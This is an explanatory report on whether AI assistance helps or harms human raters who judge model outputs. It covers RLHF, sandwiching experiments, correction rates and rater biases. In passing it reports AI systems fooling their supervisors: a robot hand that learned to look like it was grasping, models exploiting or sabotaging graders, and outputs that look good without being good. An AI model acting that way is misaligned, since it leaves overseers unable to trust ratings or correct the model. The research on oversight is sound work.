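# Whether AI assistance can make human evaluators less reliable on hard tasks

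## Why are human evaluators given AI help, and what is the worry?

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge whether the models' outputs are correct, good or safe. Outputs have become longer and more technical with each generation of models, and many raters can no longer judge them alone, so developers and researchers have begun to give raters a second AI model to help. Psychologists studied an older version of this arrangement in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Most of the experiments with language models date from 2022 onwards, and they have found both that AI help can make people's judgments more reliable and that it can make them less reliable.

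Suppose a hospital's booking program loses appointments, and a model has written a fix consisting of a diagnosis, two hundred lines of new code and a page explaining why the code works. A rater has twenty minutes to decide whether the fix is correct, but reads code slowly and can't tell from the explanation whether the code will run. Next to the answer is a critique from another model, which says the fix fails whenever two appointments start at the same time. A rater who trusts the critique will avoid approving a broken fix if it is right, but will reject a good one if it is wrong. Worse, the fix could be broken and the critique report no problems, leading the rater to drop a justified doubt.

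The critique is one kind of AI assistance, which is anything a model shows a rater to help with the judgement, such as a verdict, an explanation, evidence or a list of subtasks. To score the rater, a researcher needs a reference answer, which is the answer taken as true. Here a team of engineers could supply it by running the program on old bookings.

Raters can under-rely on a model by failing to follow it when it is right, or over-rely on it by following it when it is wrong, on items they would have judged better alone. A rater who would have erred anyway is not made worse by the model, so measuring over-reliance requires a comparison group that works unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measured over-reliance by comparing the errors of raters with and without the assistant on items where the assistant was wrong.

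### What a wrong rating does

Ratings serve three purposes, and a mistake does different damage in each.

Developers use human ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. People rate a sample of outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, and they then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model generalises a rater's mistake to other outputs, and the last step steers the original model towards outputs that score well because of that mistake. The paper describes a simulated robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using raters who saw only flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the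 viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle.

In evaluation, developers use ratings to judge how good or how dangerous a finished model is. A wrong rating can affect their decision about whether to release the model, though it doesn't change the model itself.

In monitoring, a single missed case may be the one that matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects people to confirm any costly step that follows from an automated alarm about an AI agent. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* warns that these people would read a stream of records, often about unfamiliar code, in which nearly everything is fine, and that attention fades under those conditions. There is already some evidence of this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people check the step-by-step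 record of an agent's work and found that they missed small errors with large effects.

Giving evaluators more time does not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

### Why not leave the rating to AI?

If people are this unreliable, AI models could do the grading instead, as they already often do for developers. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual human raters were right on 75.1%.

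AISI researchers Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that making a model depends on human judgement at every stage: people curate the training data, express the preferences the model learns from, audit the result and oversee the model in use. Using an AI grader moves human judgement to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. As Jain and colleagues note, developers use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them, and when a model is trained on written principles instead, people write the principles. A mistake in the labels used to train a grader may do more harm than one rater's mistake, because the grader can repeat it millions of times.

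Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. First, human judgement is biased and shifts with context. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples: an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer, a number seen beforehand skews their estimates, and they stop searching once something looks acceptable. Second, values are plural and contested, so on some questions two careful raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Third, attention and throughput are limited. Fourth, people are limited in their counterfactual reasoning, or working out what would have happened had the model acted otherwise. Fifth, raters' expertise limits what they can verify, as it does for the rater with the hospital's code.

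AI assistance mainly helps with raters' limited attention and expertise. It does little to resolve conflicts of values, and it may well make raters' judgments more biased, because seeing the AI's verdict can sway them.

There are also reasons not to trust AI graders on their own. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, list several: a grader may share blind spots with the model it grades, deceptive inputs may fool it, and a model in training may learn to exploit it. Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable grader might sabotage the ratings, and that only people can say what people want in a new situation. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if a system could predict what a careful committee would decide, the committee would not need to meet. But showing that the predictions were good would still require trustworthy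 human judgements.

### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models that outperform them, usually with AI help. Some authors use the phrase more loosely, for supervision on a limited budget. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight" because "scalable" could just mean covering many outputs.

Such methods are hard to test, because if a model outperforms everyone, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a workaround she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would under the more capable group's supervision. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes short functions, or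 people who know only English might use a dictionary to supervise translation into French. Cotra expected the less capable group to need training in the work itself, a way to split a problem among many people, and models to explain technical terms and summarise papers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs reliably. They may not use any help from experts, including written material. Experts take part only at the end, when they compare the result with what their own supervision would have achieved. Researchers can repeat the cycle with a better method, but the aim is a method that works on the first attempt with no expert to catch mistakes, because that is how people will have to supervise a model that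 no expert can match.

Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the design in two ways, and much of the later work is similar. Their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key stood in for the experts. Using an answer key makes an experiment far cheaper but leaves out the best result that experts could have obtained. Some recent work still aims for the full comparison. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe a piece of software in ordinary language and leave a model to build it, and tests how close they come to the result under expert supervision.

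### Three situations

Discussions of AI assistance often run together three situations that look the same on the rater's screen.

Sometimes the rater could check the output without help. An engineer could spend an afternoon testing the hospital's repaired program to see whether it loses bookings. AI help would save time in this case, but the engineer might then skip a test that would have found the fault.

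Sometimes a rater can verify an output only with help. A rater who spends twenty minutes reviewing booking code would never have thought of two appointments with the same start time. After reading about this case in an AI critique, the rater can trace two such bookings through the code by hand and find out whether the critique is right. Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on cases like this, and on the premise that checking an output is easier than producing it.

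Sometimes nobody can verify the output, even with AI help. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that AI assistance could enable ordinary online crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. They could read a critique of a paper and a rebuttal of the critique, and still be unable to tell which was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success and a person's approval of the work does not indicate that it is correct.

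Nearly all the experiments concern the first two situations, because researchers need reference answers to count a rater's errors, and those exist only where someone has been able to verify the answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks for a study of assisted raters and kept eight datasets. Among other things, they required reference answers that were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or a curated answer key. This requirement is sensible, but it also excludes tasks on which nobody knows the answer.

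An experimenter can partly approximate the hard case by giving lay raters string theory questions that physicists can answer. This would show how lay people fail, but not what happens when the physicists fail too. Cotra raised this problem in an appendix to her post, where she asked how anyone would verify a model that was better than all humans at a task with no clear test of success. She started by assuming techniques that had worked in sandwich experiments had a good chance of continuing to work, though she was very unsure of this. No sandwich experiment can confirm the assumption, because these experiments always rely on experts who can check the answers.

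### The worry, and the opposing expectation

The strongest version of the worry starts with a rater who cannot check an answer and must rely on visible cues, such as how confident it sounds and whether the assistant agrees with it. The assistant is also a language model, perhaps from the same developer as the model that wrote the answer, and is liable to miss the same things. The rater is therefore most likely to be falsely reassured on the items where an independent human judgement would have been useful.

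Asking more raters does not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote raised their unaided raters' score from 75.1% to 80.6%, but voting removes errors only to the extent that people make them independently. Raters who have all read the same mistaken explanation will tend to make the same errors. They will also agree with one another and feel sure, so their ratings will look like good data to a developer. Shi and colleagues note that if assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, training on human-reviewed feedback may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour.

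A commenter under Cotra's post thought the most likely way for her approach to fail was by producing a model that looks good to its supervisors without being good. The commenter compared this to a business owner who knows no law and has a lawyer draw up a contract. Although people have had centuries to solve that problem, the commenter said, an owner who also knows the law would still usually get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that this kind of failure was a major danger.

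Others reasonably expect help to improve judgement on balance. With a critique, an evaluator can check one line instead of searching two hundred, and if the critique is wrong, checking it may take only a minute. People also catch more errors than the worry assumes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns the rulings that courts make against defendants who never respond. Reviewers followed some incorrect AI recommendations, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the correct recommendations helped them more than the incorrect ones hurt. Bowman and colleagues had already found in 2022 that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant and better than they did alone.

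However, unaided reviewers in the court study did worse than the assistant on every requirement they had to check, which should temper the optimism. When the assistant is the better judge, following it improves accuracy on average, whether or not the reviewer is still thinking. Xu and colleagues saw this on the items where their model was least confident. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, and much less because they overruled wrong ones.

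## How can help raise average accuracy and still make raters worse at catching errors?

Suppose an assistant judges 80 of 100 outputs correctly, and a rater working alone judges 70 correctly. If the rater copies the assistant, the rater's score rises to 80. But the rater now catches none of the assistant's 20 mistakes, and a developer could get the same ratings without paying the rater.

The average hides this loss because it mixes items that the model gets right with items that it gets wrong. Let a be the share of items the model gets right, q1 the rater's accuracy on those items, and q0 the rater's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong, which is the correction rate. Then:

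rater accuracy = a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0

Working alone, the rater in the example might be right on 60 of the 80 items that the assistant gets right (q1 = 75%) and on 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong (q0 = 50%). Copying the assistant raises q1 to 100% and cuts q0 to zero. Average accuracy still goes up because the assistant is right four times as often as it is wrong.

Few raters copy everything, so it takes an experiment to find out how far real help moves q1 and q0.

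### A test on 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues measured both, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Depending on the item, people judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan, answered a question about facts, or picked which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item alone, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

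One kind of help was a list of up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that raters could not simply pick the one it rated highest. For the other kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit what the model had written.

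The table compares raters with and without help. The q1 levels and the last two rows are calculated from the reported figures using the formula above.

| | Candidate list (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy (a) | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Rater accuracy where the model is right (q1) | 76.3% → 83.6% | 77.6% → 89.1% |
| Correction rate (q0) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Rater accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
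| Model errors corrected, as a share of all items | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Model accuracy at which help breaks even | 69% | 56% |

The candidate list made almost no difference to overall accuracy because it had two large, opposite effects. Sonnet was wrong on roughly 1,370 items. Unaided raters corrected about 500 of these errors, and raters with the list corrected about 280. On the items that Sonnet got right, the list added about 190 correct answers, which nearly cancelled the loss.

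Raters who used the subtasks scored slightly higher overall than Gemini, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors than unaided raters did.

The candidate list often contained the right answer, but this did little to prevent errors. In one item, a chatbot gave a user statistics that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The reference answer was that this was deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. The list included that answer as an alternative, but two of the three raters who saw the list chose the other answer. This was typical of deception items where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right. On those items, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% of the time.

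The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of them on questions about different cultures, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Help could also mislead raters when the model was right. One question asked raters to identify a Danish film director by how the director's birth year related to those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters who got help saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different pre-filled fact and reached a different wrong answer. One unaided rater had found the right director after nearly ten minutes.

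### How far to trust these figures

The comparison does not prove that the help caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the list may have done worse than the subtasks because of either the method or the model. The raters were online workers, and experts might respond differently.

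These calculations also use a standalone run of Sonnet or Gemini as "the model", and its answer could differ from the advice on the rater's screen. On one set of 300 factual questions, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. The candidate list lowered raters' accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points, or about 79 items, which is more than the list's net loss across the whole study. Without those questions, the list would have raised average accuracy by about 1.3 points. Whether help appears to raise or lower average accuracy can therefore depend on which datasets are included.

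The team also found and corrected two data-handling mistakes that would have distorted the results. Some old unaided answers had been included by mistake, giving the unaided condition about seven votes per factual question while the others had about three. That gave the unaided condition an advantage, since larger groups vote more accurately. The software that read the answers had also discarded a quarter of the unaided responses to the culture questions but almost none of the subtask responses.

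Differences of a point or two in the average are therefore fragile. The fall in corrections is harder to explain away, because it was around 15 points and appeared with both kinds of help. Individual raters showed it too, without voting. When Shi and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight, individual accuracy on the items the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with the list and 10.8 points lower with subtasks.

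### When does help pay on average?

If help raises q1 by G points and lowers q0 by L points, average accuracy changes by a × G − (1 − a) × L. This is zero when a = L / (G + L). For the candidate list, G is 7.3 and L is 16.1, so the break-even point is 16.1 / 23.4, or about 69%. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, just below this point, and the average fell slightly. The subtasks had a larger gain and a smaller loss, so their break-even point was about 56%. Gemini's accuracy was well above that, and the average rose.

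So the same help can do more for average accuracy when the model is more accurate, even if raters deal with its errors no better. The fact-checker in the Google DeepMind study was right 87.7% of the time. If the candidate list affected raters the same way with a model that accurate, it would raise their average accuracy by about 4.4 points, but the share of all items on which they corrected the model would fall from 4.5% to 2.5%. In practice the effects would probably change, since a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot and raters may come to trust it more.

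The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a rater's mistake is five times as bad on an item the model got wrong as on one it got right, the break-even point for the candidate list rises from 69% to 92%. The difference could easily be that large in safety work, where rejecting a harmless plan wastes some time but approving a dangerous one may do real damage. When Shi and colleagues had people judge detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, unaided raters were right on 89.7% of them. That fell to 81.2% with the candidate list and 84.9% with subtasks, although accuracy on safe plans rose.

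A developer therefore cannot judge from average accuracy whether the human check is still working. One who wants ratings to be right as often as possible may reasonably accept fewer corrections. But if the rater is there to catch what the model misses, q0 is what matters, and it can fall by almost half while the average barely changes.

### Does the correction rate always fall?

Other experiments suggest that the pattern is common, though usually milder. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer and judgements of whether videos were fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. The reported differences imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. With those effects, advice raises average accuracy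 whenever the AI is right more than about half the time.

Their mathematical model of advice-taking helps explain why a bare verdict can make raters worse at catching errors. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with them. On a yes-or-no question, people who were already wrong agree with a wrong verdict, so it can only change the minds of people who were right. Wrong verdicts can therefore lower q0 but never raise it. To raise q0, an assistant has to give raters something besides its verdict, such as evidence that shows the verdict is wrong.

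The same data strongly challenge worries about over-reliance, because people usually stuck with their own answers. When correct advice contradicted them, they adopted it only 34% of the time, and when wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their answer 80% of the time. At these rates, ignoring good advice led to errors in about 14% of all cases, and following bad advice in less than 3%. Much of the AI in these datasets was older software that gave a prediction without an argument, and in some of the studies people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Both may have made the advice easier to resist than a fluent explanation from a language model.

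In some cases, help does not seem to reduce corrections. On the low-confidence items in Xu and colleagues' study, the two suggested answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change it significantly where the model was wrong. In the court study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, help raised accuracy by 5.3 points and cut reviewing time by about a quarter. It also raised precision, the share of reviewers' positive findings that were correct, and there was no sign that reviewers missed more of what they should have found. The court results are encouraging, but they do not directly measure how often reviewers corrected the assistant.

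### Could a system pick the better answer each time?

If people and models make different mistakes, one remedy is routing, which means deciding item by item whose answer to use. Perfect routing between Sonnet and the unaided raters in Shi and colleagues' study would give the right answer on 78.0% of items, which includes the 65.3% that Sonnet got right and the 12.7% that only the raters did. With raters who had used the candidate list, the maximum falls to about 72%, because they were right on fewer of the items Sonnet got wrong.

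Pairing a model with a person has more potential to raise accuracy than pairing it with a second model. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, where 1 would mean that they were right and wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation between a model and the unaided raters was about 0.41. On the test items, perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for perfect routing between one model and the humans, even though the humans were less accurate than either model.

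Actual routers captured very little of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone. A few pairings gained a little. One rule compared how consistent Sonnet's answers were over repeated runs with how consistent the unaided raters' were across three people, and took the more consistent answer. It scored 67.9% on the test items, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

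The routers failed mainly because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, at 64%. Sonnet could also be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, it gave the same wrong answer in every run, and the router kept that answer even though the human raters were right.

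### Do people and AI usually beat the better of the two?

Shi and colleagues' results are less surprising given the wider literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

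The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among options, as most rating does. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, though this was based on few results and could be due to chance.

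One experiment in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast using an AI that was 73% accurate on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but their data can't establish it.

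By the accuracy formula, people who reached 90% on the birds must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The 69% on hotel reviews could mean that people corrected none of the AI's errors and occasionally overruled it when it was right, or that they corrected half of its errors and wrongly overruled it much more often. Average accuracy shows that people corrected some of the AI's errors only when the team scores higher than the AI alone.

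In the review's more recent experiments, teams of people and AI no longer did measurably worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The loss was 0.56 for experiments published in 2020 and 0.47 for 2021, but the estimates for 2022 and 2023 were +0.01 and +0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. The teams' gain over people working alone was much the same in all four years, while their performance relative to the AI alone changed. The later experiments may therefore just have used AI that was weaker relative to the people, and people may not have learned to work with AI.

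The improvement did not last. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and the results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

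Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review describes an example by Hemmer and colleagues, in which a model was trained to predict how people would classify each image and passed on the images that people were predicted to classify better. This system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Dividing work this way can therefore help, at least for classifying images with a model trained for the purpose. The 2026 analysis also found an association between dividing the work and better results, but experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

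Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how well the AI did alone, so most cannot show whether people would have done better by copying it. Measurements of the correction rate are also scarce. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They found 22 and excluded several others that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people changed their answers.

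## Why do raters become more confident in wrong answers?

The correction rate counts only verdicts, so it misses the harm done when raters become more confident in wrong ones. Suppose a rater working alone wrongly approves the hospital's repaired booking program, but puts the chance that it works at 55%. With a model's explanation on the screen, the same rater approves it and is 95% sure. Both verdicts are wrong, so the correction rate doesn't change. But at 95% the rater probably won't ask an engineer to check the program, which they might have done at 55%.

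Confidence in a wrong answer can be reasonable. If a rater cannot check an answer but knows that the model is right three times out of four, 75% confidence is justified, even though a quarter of those answers will be wrong. Confidence is misplaced when it exceeds what the rater's evidence supports.

Raters' verdicts and confidence can also change separately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people did a difficult task in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation of the prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly but not their accuracy. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reread them with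 AI help. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. Nobody reread the mammograms without the AI, so some of the increase may have come from looking twice.

### Two biases in a rater's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow the machine's wrong advice. A rater makes an omission error by approving the broken booking program because an AI critique listed no faults, and would make a commission error by rejecting a working program because the critique listed a fault that did not exist. In *Automation bias in electronic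 prescribing*, people who prescribed medicines with software alerts made both kinds of error, although correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, and that belief can come from a machine's answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people to check a model's answers to specialist questions and write down how they reached their verdicts. The notes help show how the two biases can work together. A rater typically sees the model's answer before doing any research, and from then on tends to ask whether that answer is right instead of what the right answer is. The rater then looks up the claims in the model's explanation. An explanation of a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one the rater confirms is reassuring, even if the mistake lies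 elsewhere. One participant compared their findings with the AI's answer point by point, found that they matched, and accepted the answer, which was wrong.

Next, the rater treats the lack of a contradiction as proof. Another participant, who also accepted a wrong answer, wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and considered putting the probability at 100%. But a search that finds no problem justifies much more confidence only if it would probably have exposed an error. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and research never casts doubt on a right answer. Finding nothing then justifies 97% confidence if the research would expose nine in ten wrong answers, but only 81% if it would expose three in ten. A lay person who reads about the law of evidence for twenty minutes would probably expose closer to three in ten, but may feel that the search was thorough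 enough to expose nine.

Finally, a rater who is still unsure may defer to the model because it is usually right. One participant who did not understand a legal question felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A rater who defers at this point can count the same evidence twice, since the model's track record was already a reason to trust the answer before the research began. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

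### People who beat both the model and themselves

The first sandwiching experiment with a chat assistant had much more hopeful results. Bowman and colleagues used an early Anthropic assistant and two sets of four-option questions. The MMLU set contained exam questions on specialised subjects. The QuALITY set tested understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and people had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

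| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People's average confidence, alone → with the model | 54% → 80% | 38% → 75% |
| Calibration error, alone → with the model (points) | 6 → 12 | 17 → 7 |

People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the best result from the model alone, and far higher than people without it. These figures exclude the strongest person on each set, who scored 84% and 89% without help and so had little need of the model. The exclusion matters because there were so few people, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it made them less likely to see cases where help was useless.

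Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. AI assistance reduced it on the stories, where people working alone had been underconfident, but doubled it on the exam questions. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the result had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions. Only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong and nobody would have had reason to check them again.

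The difference between the two sets is probably partly due to what people could verify. On the stories, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them. On the exam questions, they had no outside source, so they questioned the model further, often clearing its memory and asking separately whether each option was true or false. This exposed some mistakes, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. One question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. Over three fresh conversations, the model gave a favorable description of the democratic group, answered "true" for a democratic leader producing the most work, and answered "false" for an authoritarian one. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

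### Did people check the model or follow it?

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examination had contributed to the gains. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before an incorrect one, and they did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was larger, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. There was no such relationship on the stories.

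If people did work this way, we can learn little about oversight from the results. Their advantage would come from knowing things the model didn't, so it would shrink as models learned more. Once a model knew everything the rater knew, a rater using the same strategy would just be copying the model.

A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the exam results. People alone got 57.2% right on four-option questions, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer on all the others, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score about 76%, almost exactly their actual score. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points too low. People may have made up the difference by checking quotations, or by getting the model to reason step by step, which improved its answers.

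However, the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions people cannot answer as on the others. This is generous, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study. If the model did worse on the questions people cannot answer, simply deferring to it would not have been enough to reach 75%.

The message counts are weaker evidence, because people may send more messages about questions they find hard, and they are more likely to get those questions wrong however carefully they weigh the replies. Longer conversations were not associated with wrong answers on the stories or in a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which counts somewhat against this objection. But the time limit may have kept the story conversations short, and the later experiment used only questions that few participants could answer, so difficulty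 may have varied less. People also sent about five messages per exam question, when one would have been enough to get the model's answer, which is evidence against pure deference.

Know-or-defer therefore probably explains part of the gain on the exam questions, but we can't tell how much because the transcripts don't record what people believed before they asked the model.

### Questions that few raters could answer

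Recchia and colleagues kept such a record in a preliminary experiment with 192 people from Prolific. Each person got four two-option questions, one on each of contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then again after questioning OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time.

The model answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. People who had questioned it answered 69% correctly, significantly less than if they had copied its answers. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

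The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports how people did when the model was wrong. Unaided, people had answered 55% of all questions correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Each person faced exactly one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) still got it right, fewer than guessing would give. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them, so some of them certainly did more than defer to the model.

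Seeing both arguments seems to have made people less deferential. Those who saw both roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while the others multiplied them by about five. People who saw both were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But their stated probabilities scored worse overall. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model being right on three questions out of four, which rewards people who defer to it confidently. People can therefore get good calibration scores, as well as good average accuracy, by trusting the model uncritically.

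### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in that experiment had little time and could not look anything up. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave them 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. On each question, participants estimated the probability that each option was correct, read an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

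In this set-up, called open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers and the rater decides whether to accept it. Many earlier experiments used ordinary consultancy, in which researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. A rater who always trusts such a model does no better than chance, so those experiments do not reproduce the temptation to trust a model that is usually right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using a model typically reviews a single answer from it.

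Open consultancy is also hard to beat. When Recchia and colleagues published their results, they knew of no oversight method that had outperformed it with human judges and a leading model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested it with AI models as judges. The judges did well when the consultant chose the right answer but badly when it chose a wrong one. They did better when the researchers had assigned the wrong answer, perhaps because a model that chooses its own answers errs mainly on harder questions.

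Their own attempt did not. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the questions included the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options. Another asked whether there was a better translation than either option, which could not help anyone choose between them.

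People with this guidance were right on 73% of the questions and people without it on 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have scored 75% by copying GPT-4. A separate group of ten people who did their research without AI scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results don't show that people do as well alone.

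The guidance was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the research questions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People with guidance moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as people without it, and moved somewhat less towards its correct ones.

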